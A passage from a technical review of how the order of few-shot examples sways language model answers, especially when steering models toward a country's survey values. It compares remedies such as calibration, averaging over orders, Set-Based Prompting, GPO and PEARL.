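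Batorski and Swoboda's PLR makes the search more efficient when the list is long. It gives each example a weight and builds an order by drawing examples one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their weights. If three examples have weights 4, 1 and 1, the first has a 4/6 chance of leading the list, and each of the two orders that start with it has a probability of 1/3. The weights start equal, and PLR draws a batch of orders, scores them on labelled questions, and adjusts the weights to make orders like the best-scoring fifth more likely. After several rounds of this, it draws a final batch and keeps the order that does best on a separate set of questions.

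A single set of weights can't represent a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second", so one version of PLR combines four sets. The table shows this version's average accuracy on five labelling tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The random search tried as many orders as PLR did.

| Examples in the prompt | Fixed order | Random search | PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 73.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
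| 16 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 78.0% | 79.9% |

With four examples, random search achieves nearly all of the gain because there are only 24 orders to try. A steering prompt with five demonstrations has 120 possible orders, so a developer could test them all and would have little use for PLR. Batorski and Swoboda tested only models with seven or eight billion weights. PLR also has to be rerun for each new task.

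### Reporting only the best order

If the scores of 24 orders have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best order will typically score about 4 points above the average, even if all the differences are due to chance. Testing the chosen order on new questions, as Li et al. and Batorski and Swoboda did, removes the part of this advantage that comes from chance.

With values, the person running the search also decides what counts as a good result, and new questions don't solve that problem. A company that wants to show that its model respects Japanese values could try all 120 orders and publish the one with the highest agreement, while a critic could publish the one with the lowest. Both would report their results accurately but mislead readers about how the model usually behaves.

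Batorski and Swoboda warn that optimising the order can fit a prompt too closely to the questions used in the search, and can reinforce biased behaviour by giving some examples more influence. If the order of the examples carries no information, there is no reason to think the best-scoring order represents Japan better than any other. It may score well only because its position effects offset some other bias in the model. Researchers who search for an order should therefore publish the average and range of scores for all the orders they tried, along with the best score.

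### Correcting for answer bias

Calibration keeps the order and adjusts the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by replacing the real question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". With one pair of example reviews, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, when a neutral model would give 50%. They then divide the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input. For a real review that the model rates 60% positive, this gives

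```
positive:   0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97
negative:   0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05
```

Rescaling the two results to add up to 100% gives "positive" a 48% chance, so the model's answer changes. With two answers, this is the same as subtracting the log-odds for the empty input from the log-odds for the review. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the results from three empty inputs. The correction takes almost no extra compute and raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

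Calibration did not remove the effect of order when Lu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, even though the bias estimate uses the same examples in the same order as the real prompt. Accuracy rose considerably but still varied a lot between orders. One likely reason is that calibration makes the same correction to every question, while a change of order can affect some questions more than others. In this invented example, positive log-odds mean "yes".

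| | Log-odds, order 1 | Log-odds, order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Question 1, before correction | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Question 1, after correction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Question 2, before correction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Question 2, after correction | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The correction makes the two orders give exactly the same result on question 1 but different results on question 2, where the order had made no difference.

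For values, calibration can also remove part of the steering. An empty review has no sentiment, so 50% is a reasonable target. But an agreeable persona may favor "yes" even when there is no question. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for the empty input and 75% for a real statement, calibration lowers the 75% to 43% and changes the answer to "no". The empty input alone can't show how much of the 80% comes from the persona and how much comes from copying "yes" from the examples.

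Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) point out in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* that calibration methods and most scores for choosing an order need a known list of answers. This makes them hard to apply to a chatbot's advice about an ageing parent. When the model writes freely, Zhao and colleagues correct only the first token. Saglam and Kalogerias instead adjust the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens when they enter the network, until the model predicts the answers in the demonstrations more confidently. This needs no list of answers and leaves the wording unchanged. On a test of whether models could infer a format rule, accuracy rose from 17% to 36% for Qwen3-4B but stayed at 7% for Gemma 2-2B.

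Their method isn't designed to make order irrelevant. Part of its confidence score rewards demonstrations that become easier to predict as the list goes on, which depends on their order. The method also requires access to the model's embeddings, which developers of closed models don't normally provide.

### Averaging over orders

A researcher can also accept that results differ between orders and average over several of them. If the orders are drawn at random, averaging over k of them divides the order-related standard deviation by √k. For example, if the standard deviation between orders is 8 points, the average over 16 orders has a standard deviation of 8/√16 = 2 points, but it requires 16 times as many model runs as a single order.

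With five demonstrations, averaging over five orders may work nearly as well as averaging over all 120. Repeatedly moving the first demonstration to the end of the list produces five rotations, in which every demonstration appears in every position once. If a demonstration's effect on the log-odds depends only on its content and position, averaging the log-odds over these rotations gives the same result as averaging over all 120 orders. Real models don't fully meet this condition, partly because the causal mask lets each demonstration influence the ones after it, and the rotations mostly keep the same neighbours together.

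Averaging over orders doesn't remove a bias that all the orders share, as in the three-example persona calculation, or the variation that comes from the choice of examples. Suppose the choice of examples contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and their order contributes 4, for a total of 5 (√(9 + 16)). Averaging one set over 16 orders reduces this to 3.2, while averaging over 16 different sets, each in a random order, reduces it to 1.25 with the same number of runs. A researcher with plenty of survey answers is therefore better off changing the examples as well as their order.

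When Chlon and colleagues averaged a model's predictions over 16 orders on 1,200 MMLU questions, accuracy barely changed, from 69.9% for a typical single order to 70.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The averaged predictions were wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in every order. On school maths problems turned into multiple-choice questions, averaging over eight orders made the probabilities slightly more accurate, but the share of right answers stayed near 43%.

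Averaging may be more useful for values than these results suggest, because the probabilities themselves can be the goal. A researcher estimating how many Japanese people would choose freedom needs an accurate percentage, whereas exam accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest. The method of combining the answers also matters. If a model choosing between "freedom" and "equality" gives "freedom" a probability of 55% in two orders and 10% in a third, a majority vote picks "freedom", but the average probability is 40%, which favours "equality". Either method is appropriate only when the order carries no meaning.

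Averaging over orders gives a more stable estimate, but results from any single order can still fall far from that average. Suppose a company averages 16 orders and finds that its steered model agrees with the Japanese majority 70% of the time, give or take 2 points. If it then releases a chatbot with the demonstrations in one order, the standard deviation for a single order is still 8 points, so agreement of 62% or 78% would be unsurprising.

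The company would have to run all 16 prompts for every answer to give users the benefit of averaging. For free text, it would need to average the next-token probabilities, pick a token, add it to all 16 prompts and repeat. Shuffling the demonstrations for each conversation takes much less compute and ensures that no single order affects every user, but two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

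### Running the examples separately

Zhang and colleagues' Batch-ICL makes the order irrelevant by processing each example separately. The model runs on the question several times, each time with a single example before it. At a chosen layer, the method averages the attention heads' outputs at the end of the question across these runs. The model then runs on the question without examples, with the average substituted at the same layer, and completes its prediction. The method is permutation-invariant because an average doesn't depend on the order of its inputs.

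Batch-ICL was more accurate than ordinary prompting on all five labelling tasks with both sizes of Llama-2. The improvement ranged from 0.6 points on news topics to 26.4 points on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, both with the smaller model. It was also faster, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, so several short prompts need less than one long one. With four examples, labelling a set of news articles took 513 seconds instead of 697.

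The results still varied between runs. On film reviews with the smaller model, the standard deviation over ten runs rose from 6.4 to 9.2 points. The order of the examples can't cause this remaining variation, so it presumably comes from which examples the prompt contains.

Averaging the runs creates a problem for steering, because evidence from different examples doesn't accumulate. Suppose each of five examples adds 1 to the log-odds of a persona's answer, which start at −4. Together they would bring the log-odds to 1, a probability of 73%. The average of five one-example runs is only −3, or 5%. This is a rough guide, since Batch-ICL averages internal vectors and not log-odds, but its formula also gives the examples the combined strength of one typical example. That may be enough to show a model how to label news, but it is less likely to work for the personas Bigelow and colleagues studied,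 which often took many examples to establish.

When each example gets its own run, the model also can't use examples in combination. Knowing that someone is religious and supports legal abortion tells us more about them than knowing either answer alone, but no run contains both. Zhang and colleagues note that examples can be more useful when they interact, and offer a version that repeats the averaging at later layers so that each example's effect can build on the others'.

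The method is also harder to apply to long answers because the final run contains no examples. Either the averaged vector has to sustain the whole persona for several paragraphs, or the software has to repeat the procedure for every new token. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to translation, but there the source sentence supplies the content of the answer. The method also requires labelled questions to choose the layer. Users of closed models can't apply it because it needs access to the network's internals.

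### Describing the values instead

Adding examples to a short prompt does not reliably reduce order sensitivity, though using hundreds of examples helped on labelling tasks. A description such as "answer as if you are from Japan" avoids the problem because it contains no examples.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested descriptions on four recent models, using 101 World Values Survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country. They compared prompts in which the user said which country they were from, asked the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers, and compared it with the gap for an English prompt that named no country.

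| Model | Gap with no country named | Reduction: answer as if from there | Reduction: predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gives only one answer. If a population is split 60 to 40 between two options, even the majority answer leaves a gap of 0.4. But the models also made many changes in the wrong direction. When GPT-5.4 predicted someone's answer, its responses moved by 0.26 on average and ended up only 0.07 closer to the real answers.

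Using descriptions therefore makes models sensitive to wording instead of order. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked better than asking the model to adopt a persona. This is more useful to a researcher simulating a survey than to a developer whose chatbot has to speak as the persona. Saying where the user was from had less effect, and slightly widened the gap for Qwen.

The descriptions worked best on well-known differences between countries, especially religion. They did poorly on trust in institutions and on some questions about democracy. They helped least with Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models needed smaller and more selective changes. A description might therefore be enough to show how a country weighs freedom against security, one of the questions on which the models improved most, while an example would be more useful for showing how much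 the country trusts the press. Wedgwood and colleagues used no examples, so combining them with descriptions remains to be tested.

### Asking the model to resist the context

A developer could also add a sentence telling the model not to be swayed by irrelevant features of the prompt. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested a similar reminder on five open models in *Reading Too Much into Context*. They showed each model a real Reddit post that favoured one side of a choice, such as buying or renting a home, then asked it to decide for a fictional person. The posts gave opinions and personal experiences but no facts about that person.

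Replacing a post in favour of buying with one in favour of renting changed the probability of choosing to buy by 55.5 percentage points. When the prompt ended with a request to remain objective, the change was still 46.5 points. The request reduced the change from 39.9 to 32.1 points for a choice between wind and nuclear power, and from 27.8 to 23.7 points for one between remote and office work. It therefore removed only 15% to 20% of the effect.

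Letting the model reason first didn't help either. In a separate test on workplace decisions, Qwen3-32B read reports of success or failure in unrelated settings. Its thinking mode increased its sensitivity to the favourable reports by 23.5 points.

These experiments used opinions and reports instead of demonstrations and didn't vary their order. An objectivity reminder also suits steering poorly, because the examples are supposed to influence the answer. It would make more sense to tell the model that the examples all describe one population and that their order is arbitrary. This probably wouldn't help much, since Falck and colleagues found drift despite a similar statement.

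A smaller effect after a reminder can also be misleading. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models to evaluate external information critically in the workplace decisions, the effect of unfavourable reports fell from 14.1 to 8.9 points. But the models also became more cautious when they had read no report, with the share of less cautious choices falling from 42.7% to 34.2%. The gap shrank mainly because this baseline had moved towards the cautious answers that the reports encouraged, which Zheng and colleagues call "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness". A reminder about order could similarly shrink the order effect by making the model ignore the examples. Comparing its answers with the zero-shot answers would reveal this.

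## Remedies that change the architecture or the training

Researchers have also built networks whose output cannot depend on the order of examples, and trained ordinary models to be less sensitive to it. They built one of the earlier designs to predict the opinions of groups.

### A module that treats survey answers as a set

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) presents GPO, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small separate transformer (the type of attention-based network that language models use). The added transformer uses some of a group's survey answers to predict the others.

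Each possible answer to each question is one data point. The language model converts the question and answer into a single vector, x, by averaging its vectors for all the tokens. The number y is the share of the group that chose that answer. For Japan, one point would combine the vector for "Which matters more, freedom or equality? Freedom" with the number 0.572. Training repeats these steps:

```
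1. Pick a training group at random, such as one country.
2. Split its data points at random into known points and targets,
   keeping all the answers to a question on the same side.
3. Give the module x and y for the known points, but only x
   for the targets, with 0 in place of y.
4. Have the module predict y for every target.
5. Adjust the module's weights to make the real values more probable.
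```

After training, the module can use a few answers from a group that was not in its training data to predict that group's other answers, with no further changes to its weights.

Its predictions are the same whatever the order of the known answers. The module has no positional encoding, so how much attention a target gives to each known point depends only on their content. The target's new vector is a weighted sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

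```
new vector = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + w3·v3
```

Here v1, v2 and v3 are the vectors of three known points and the w's are the attention weights. The known points can also attend to one another with no causal mask, so reordering them doesn't change their own vectors either. The same argument applies to every layer.

Without the positional encoding, the module would normally be unable to tell which answer belonged to which question. GPO avoids this by joining x and y into one token. Each answer option is also its own point, so the order in which a survey lists its options shouldn't matter unless the text of the question includes the list.

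Zhao, Dang and Grover tested GPO on 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries, using two 2023 language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat. They scored how closely the predicted distribution of answers matched the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. On average, GPO scored 7.1% higher than the next-best method on the American groups and 8.4% higher on the countries. It was also the most accurate method for individual respondents.

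On the American groups, ordinary few-shot prompting with 15 or 20 examples of a group's answers gave the language models worse scores than using no examples. Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect that the format was unfamiliar to the models. The examples also gave a percentage for every option, while the model had to choose just one, and this mismatch may have lowered the scores further.

To find out whether GPO's design helped, they replaced its module with a standard transformer:

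| Share of groups used for training | GPO | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| 60% | 0.820 | 0.782 |
| 80% | 0.799 | 0.772 |

GPO was better than the standard transformer on every split, by 0.018 to 0.038. The caption mentions both datasets, but these are probably the results for countries, since GPO scored 0.92 to 0.95 on the American groups elsewhere in the paper. Unlike GPO, the standard transformer had a positional encoding and a causal mask, and it predicted the targets one after another, so each prediction could affect the next. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from ignoring the order of the known answers.

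Only the added module is permutation-invariant, and the scores measure the module's predictions, not anything the language model wrote. To influence a chatbot, a developer could have it write several replies and use the module to pick the one it predicts the group would prefer, or fine-tune the chatbot on the module's scores. Zhao, Dang and Grover describe both options but tested only multiple-choice questions. Choosing between replies wouldn't help if none of them reflected Japanese views.

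GPO also predicts each answer separately, so it can't simulate one person whose answers fit together. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (Hassan, Loka and colleagues, 2025) studies the same family of networks, though not language models or values. If such a network uses each prediction as evidence for the next, the order of the predictions matters, even though the order of the original data still doesn't. The paper suggests averaging over several prediction orders, which restores invariance only approximately.

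### Learning from a user's choices

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, apply a similar idea to individual users. The examples are choices between two options, and a small network converts each choice into a vector. The method averages these vectors and passes the result to a second network, which produces a summary of the user:

```
summary = g( average of f(choice 1), ..., f(choice n) )
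```

The average is the same in any order, so the summary is too. A reward model (a network that scores replies by how much someone would like them) then uses this summary to predict the user's other choices.

In one test, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Half of the simulated users always preferred the larger number, and the other half preferred whichever number was closer to 0.5. The two types disagree on half of all random pairs, so a model that doesn't know a user's type can predict only 75% of choices correctly. A single choice on which the types disagree reveals the user's type. After n random choices, an ideal learner would therefore predict the next one correctly with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.5ⁿ.

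| Choices given | Accuracy of the model | Ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The model learned quickly and its output didn't depend on order at all, but it was less accurate than it could have been. This may be because averaging dilutes the one revealing choice among several uninformative ones.

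Kobalczyk and colleagues also steer the language model itself. Another network turns the user's choices into multipliers for some of the model's weights, so the examples never appear in the prompt and their order can't affect the text. The users in this experiment were also simulated. One type always chose the more helpful of two replies, and the other chose the more honest one.

### Removing order inside the language model

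A model's response to a few-shot prompt depends on the order of the examples because of the causal mask and the positional encoding. In *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) changed only the encoding. They trained small transformers to infer a linear formula from examples, and in one version they gave every position the same encoding. This version performed better than the standard one when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

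They see this as strong evidence that invariance helps a model generalise. But in their tests, a simple network that averages its examples, and so is exactly invariant, did worse than the standard transformer when the inputs shifted moderately and better only when they shifted further. The version with identical encodings is closer to invariance but not exactly invariant, since a causal mask can still convey order. In a language model, identical encodings would also obscure the order of the words within each example.

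Set-Based Prompting keeps the word order within each example. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, restart the position count at the beginning of each example, and change the mask so that examples can't draw on one another. With two demonstrations, the positions might be:

```
                  Positions    Can draw on
Instruction       1–10         the instruction
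Demonstration A   11–20        the instruction and A
Demonstration B   11–18        the instruction and B
Open statement    21–30        everything before it
```

If A and B swap places in the prompt, every token keeps its position number and can draw on the same tokens as before. The output therefore stays the same, apart from rounding error, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove this for any set of passages. The method doesn't change the model's weights. The open statement can draw on all the examples together, whereas Batch-ICL runs each example separately.

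Most of their tests applied the method to the answer options in multiple-choice questions. On a set of common-sense questions, every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored within the range of its ordinary version. But they define this range generously. Its lower end is the share of questions the ordinary model gets right in both the original and reversed order, and its upper end is the share it gets right in at least one. If a model gets 50% right in both orders and another 20% in only one, its average accuracy is 60%, yet a score of 51% with the method would count as within the range.

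A test on MMLU with all 24 orders of the answer options is more informative. The method did at least as well as a typical order for the Llama-2 models, but about as badly as the worst order for Llama 3.

They also ran a small test on demonstrations. The prompt had four labelled sentences from financial news. Three shared a label, and the sentence with the other label came first or last. With Set-Based Prompting, accuracy was often above the ordinary model's range. This is encouraging for few-shot steering, but labelling financial news is much simpler than expressing a country's values.

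McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy can fall because the model does less computation, the examples can't provide context for one another, and the model never encountered this input format in training. They also noticed that post-trained models became more like their original versions, for example by giving longer answers. A developer using the method for steering would need to check that it didn't weaken other behaviour from post-training.

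Fine-tuning can address the unfamiliar format. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained a model on prompts in this format and report significantly better accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of which were not in the training data. The added training makes the method less convenient, since the original version requires none.

In *Rethinking Invariance in In-context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that isolating the examples from one another loses too much information. Their alternative, InvICL, lets each example use information from all the others.

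| Design | What a demonstration can draw on | Exactly invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal model | itself and earlier demonstrations | no |
| Identical positional encodings | itself and earlier demonstrations | no |
| Set-Based Prompting | only itself and the instruction | yes |
| Full attention | all the demonstrations | only if positions carry no order |
| InvICL | the other demonstrations, but not its own answer | yes |

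During training, an ordinary language model learns from every example in a prompt by predicting the example's answer from the text before it. With full attention, the answer is already visible, so the model could copy it and learn nothing. InvICL hides each example's own answer and predicts it from all the other examples. An attention mask lets it do this for every example in one pass.

Fang and colleagues report that InvICL was more accurate than earlier invariant methods on most benchmarks, and more accurate than ordinary prompting on most of them too. They also found that the earlier methods, including Batch-ICL, often did worse than ordinary prompting. Batch-ICL's developers had found that it did better than ordinary prompting on all five of their labelling tasks. Fang and colleagues used the same settings but removed the task instructions from the prompts, so Batch-ICL's advantage may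 depend on those instructions.

### Compressing the examples

The model can also receive the examples as vectors instead of text. *Exemplar-Derived Soft Prompts for Efficient and Effective Domain Adaptation* (Jain, Reps and colleagues, 2025) converts them into a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the question. The method is called MHA-ESP, and an earlier version was called MHA-RAG.

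For each question, the method retrieves similar examples, usually five, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector. Each of one to eight attention heads then takes a weighted sum of these vectors, with weights that depend on the question, and each sum becomes one vector of the soft prompt. The examples have no positional encoding, so the soft prompt is exactly the same in every order. Training changes only the small network that produces the soft prompt, not the language model's weights.

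On three tasks about the properties of molecules, the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's score across five random shuffles of the examples was 2.3 to 8.5 points with ordinary prompting and zero with MHA-ESP. Across all models and tasks, MHA-ESP scored 18.85 points higher than ordinary prompting on average. Much of this advantage may come from training, because MHA-ESP was trained on about 1,400 to 26,000 examples per task and ordinary prompting involved no training. Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it also involves training, and it beat MHA-ESP for two of the three models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

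The same experiments show how much the choice of examples can still matter. On one task, predicting whether a molecule blocks a particular enzyme, Qwen3-4B's score with MHA-ESP rose from 59.9 with one example to 76.3 with five, then fell to 52.4 with ten. The test set had only 100 molecules, but Llama-3.2-3B's score also fell by 13 points between five and ten examples. Jain and colleagues think the extra examples were less relevant and added noise.

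For value steering, a developer would have to train the network on many survey questions with known answers. The training also requires access to the language model's internal calculations, which isn't available for closed models.

### Training a model to tolerate any order

Developers can also train a model to give similar answers whatever the order of the examples, without redesigning it. In *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) first compared models with a causal mask to models that use full attention on the prompt. They gave each model ten examples in 20 random orders and took a majority vote of its answers. They then counted the questions that the vote got right but the model got wrong in at least one order.

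On film reviews with five possible ratings, this share was 58.4% for Llama-2-chat-13B, which has a causal mask, and 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL, which uses full attention. The models also differ in their training data, so the mask may not explain the whole gap. Flan-T5-XXL was steadier but less accurate, with 36.4% of its majority votes correct compared with 48.3% for Llama-2-chat-13B. It still wasn't exactly invariant to order, because its positional encoding conveyed the order of the examples.

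InfoAC, a fine-tuning method, has two goals. The first is to give each early example a vector similar to the one it would have had in last place, where its vector could incorporate information from all the others. A frozen copy of the original model supplies these target vectors. The second is to produce similar final vectors when the same examples appear in different orders. Neither goal uses the correct answers to the training questions.

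The table shows the share of questions with inconsistent answers, as defined above, for Llama-2-chat-7B.

| Task | Before training | Early examples adjusted | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with five ratings | 56.6% | 27.1% | 15.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 74.9% | 37.1% | 9.5% |
| Next number in a sequence | 37.9% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly on all three tasks. Training used ten examples per prompt, and the improvement was smaller with much longer prompts. With 50 film reviews, the inconsistent share fell from 64.3% to 38.5%.

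Training for consistency is risky for value steering, because a model could become perfectly consistent by ignoring its examples. Xiang and colleagues tested only tasks with right answers. On those tasks, stable accuracy is some evidence that the model still uses its examples, although a model can often label film reviews without any. With a persona, a researcher would have to check that different examples still produce different values.

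*PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model on the example orders with which it performs worst. A second, smaller network proposes an order that should make the language model do badly, and the language model then trains on that order. Training alternates between the two networks. The developers discard the smaller one at the end, so using the finished model takes no extra computation.

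Researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others, including common-sense questions and dialogue. Each prompt had four examples, which can be arranged in 24 orders. The scores below are out of 100 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Training method | Average order | Worst order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
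| Fine-tuning with shuffled examples | 57.7 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| InfoAC | 58.6 | 33.0 | 25.6 |
| PEARL | 63.1 | 39.6 | 23.5 |

PEARL raised both scores, but a large gap remained. The "worst order" is chosen separately for each question, using the correct answer, so no single order would give a score as low as 30.6. A dialogue reply can also lose points for saying the same thing in different words. The gap therefore exaggerates what users would notice, but it is still a fair way to compare the four training methods.

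Shuffling the examples during training raised the worst-order score by only 1.2 points. This small gain is a reason for caution about Spectrum Tuning, which also shuffles its examples, although it trains on a much wider range of data about people and sources. PEARL's advantage also carried over to longer prompts. After training on prompts with five examples, it averaged 70.4 on prompts with 64, compared with 68.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

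PEARL came much closer to order invariance on a simpler problem. A small model trained from scratch with PEARL to infer linear formulas from five examples had an average error of 0.87 and an error of 1.33 on the worst ordering. With standard training, the errors were 1.28 and 5.03.

Neither PEARL nor InfoAC guarantees the same answer for every order of the examples. One way to guarantee it would be for the model to learn to undo any shuffle, so that it always works from the same standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a causal transformer made only of attention layers can't learn this, but that it becomes possible with extra "scratch" tokens added to the input. The proof doesn't rule out other ways of making the answer independent of order.

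### What an invariance guarantee leaves open

If a program sorts the demonstrations into a standard order, such as alphabetical, before sending them to the model, every shuffle produces the same prompt. The output is then permutation-invariant if the most probable answer is always chosen. This method requires no training and works even with closed models.

However, sorting doesn't remove the model's position bias. In the prompt for Japan, the demonstration about freedom and security starts with "Between", so it would come first. If the developer reworded it as "Which matters more, freedom or security?", it would move to last place, next to the open statement. The order effect would then look like an effect of wording. Unlike sorting, Set-Based Prompting and GPO give no example an advantage for its position.

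Even these methods guarantee only that the same set of examples produces the same output distribution in any order. Fang and colleagues point out that a model with a constant output is also invariant, although it learns nothing from its examples. An invariant model can also be wrong about what the examples imply. If it associates trust in the press with valuing equality over freedom, it will make the same error about Japan in all 120 orders. The guarantee also does not show that steering will carry over from survey questions to ordinary conversation.

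The output can still change when a developer replaces or rewords an example. GPO gets its vectors by running the survey questions through a language model, so a different wording leads to a different vector. Numbering the demonstrations would put order back into the text. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that, for this reason, numbering answer options removes the guarantee of Set-Based Prompting.

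Survey prompts add a further complication because they contain nested sets. The five demonstrations form an unordered set, and so do the two options within each demonstration. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested only one unordered set per prompt and left nested sets to future work. A developer who used their version to remove the order of the demonstrations would still have to randomise or counterbalance the options.

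Of these methods, only GPO was tested on survey answers from real groups, using two language models from 2023. Kobalczyk and colleagues used simulated preferences. The experiments with Set-Based Prompting, InvICL, MHA-ESP, InfoAC and PEARL measured performance on other tasks, mostly with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. None of these experiments tested value steering in a current leading model.

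Set-Based Prompting would be fairly simple to test on values with an open model. Researchers could run the prompt for Japan in all 120 ordinary orders and once with the demonstrations as a set, then compare each result with the survey. They should also run the prompt without demonstrations, to check that the method hasn't removed the steering along with the order effect.

### When order carries meaning

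An invariant method can't use order even when order matters, such as when a later statement corrects an earlier one. Developers can often avoid this problem by putting the relevant information in the text. If the statements begin with "In 2005" and "In 2025", a model can tell which is newer without knowing their order in the prompt. Set-Based Prompting also lets the developer choose which passages to treat as a set, so the user's survey answers could go in the set and a later correction could follow as ordinary text.

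Training for tolerance is less selective, because it changes the weights used for every prompt. A model trained to ignore the order of examples might also pay less attention to order in a conversation or a set of dated emails. Whether this happens is unknown, because the evaluations of InfoAC and PEARL don't include tasks in which the order of the examples matters. A developer could reduce the risk by including such tasks in the training, or by using the new weights only for prompts whose examples have no meaningful order.
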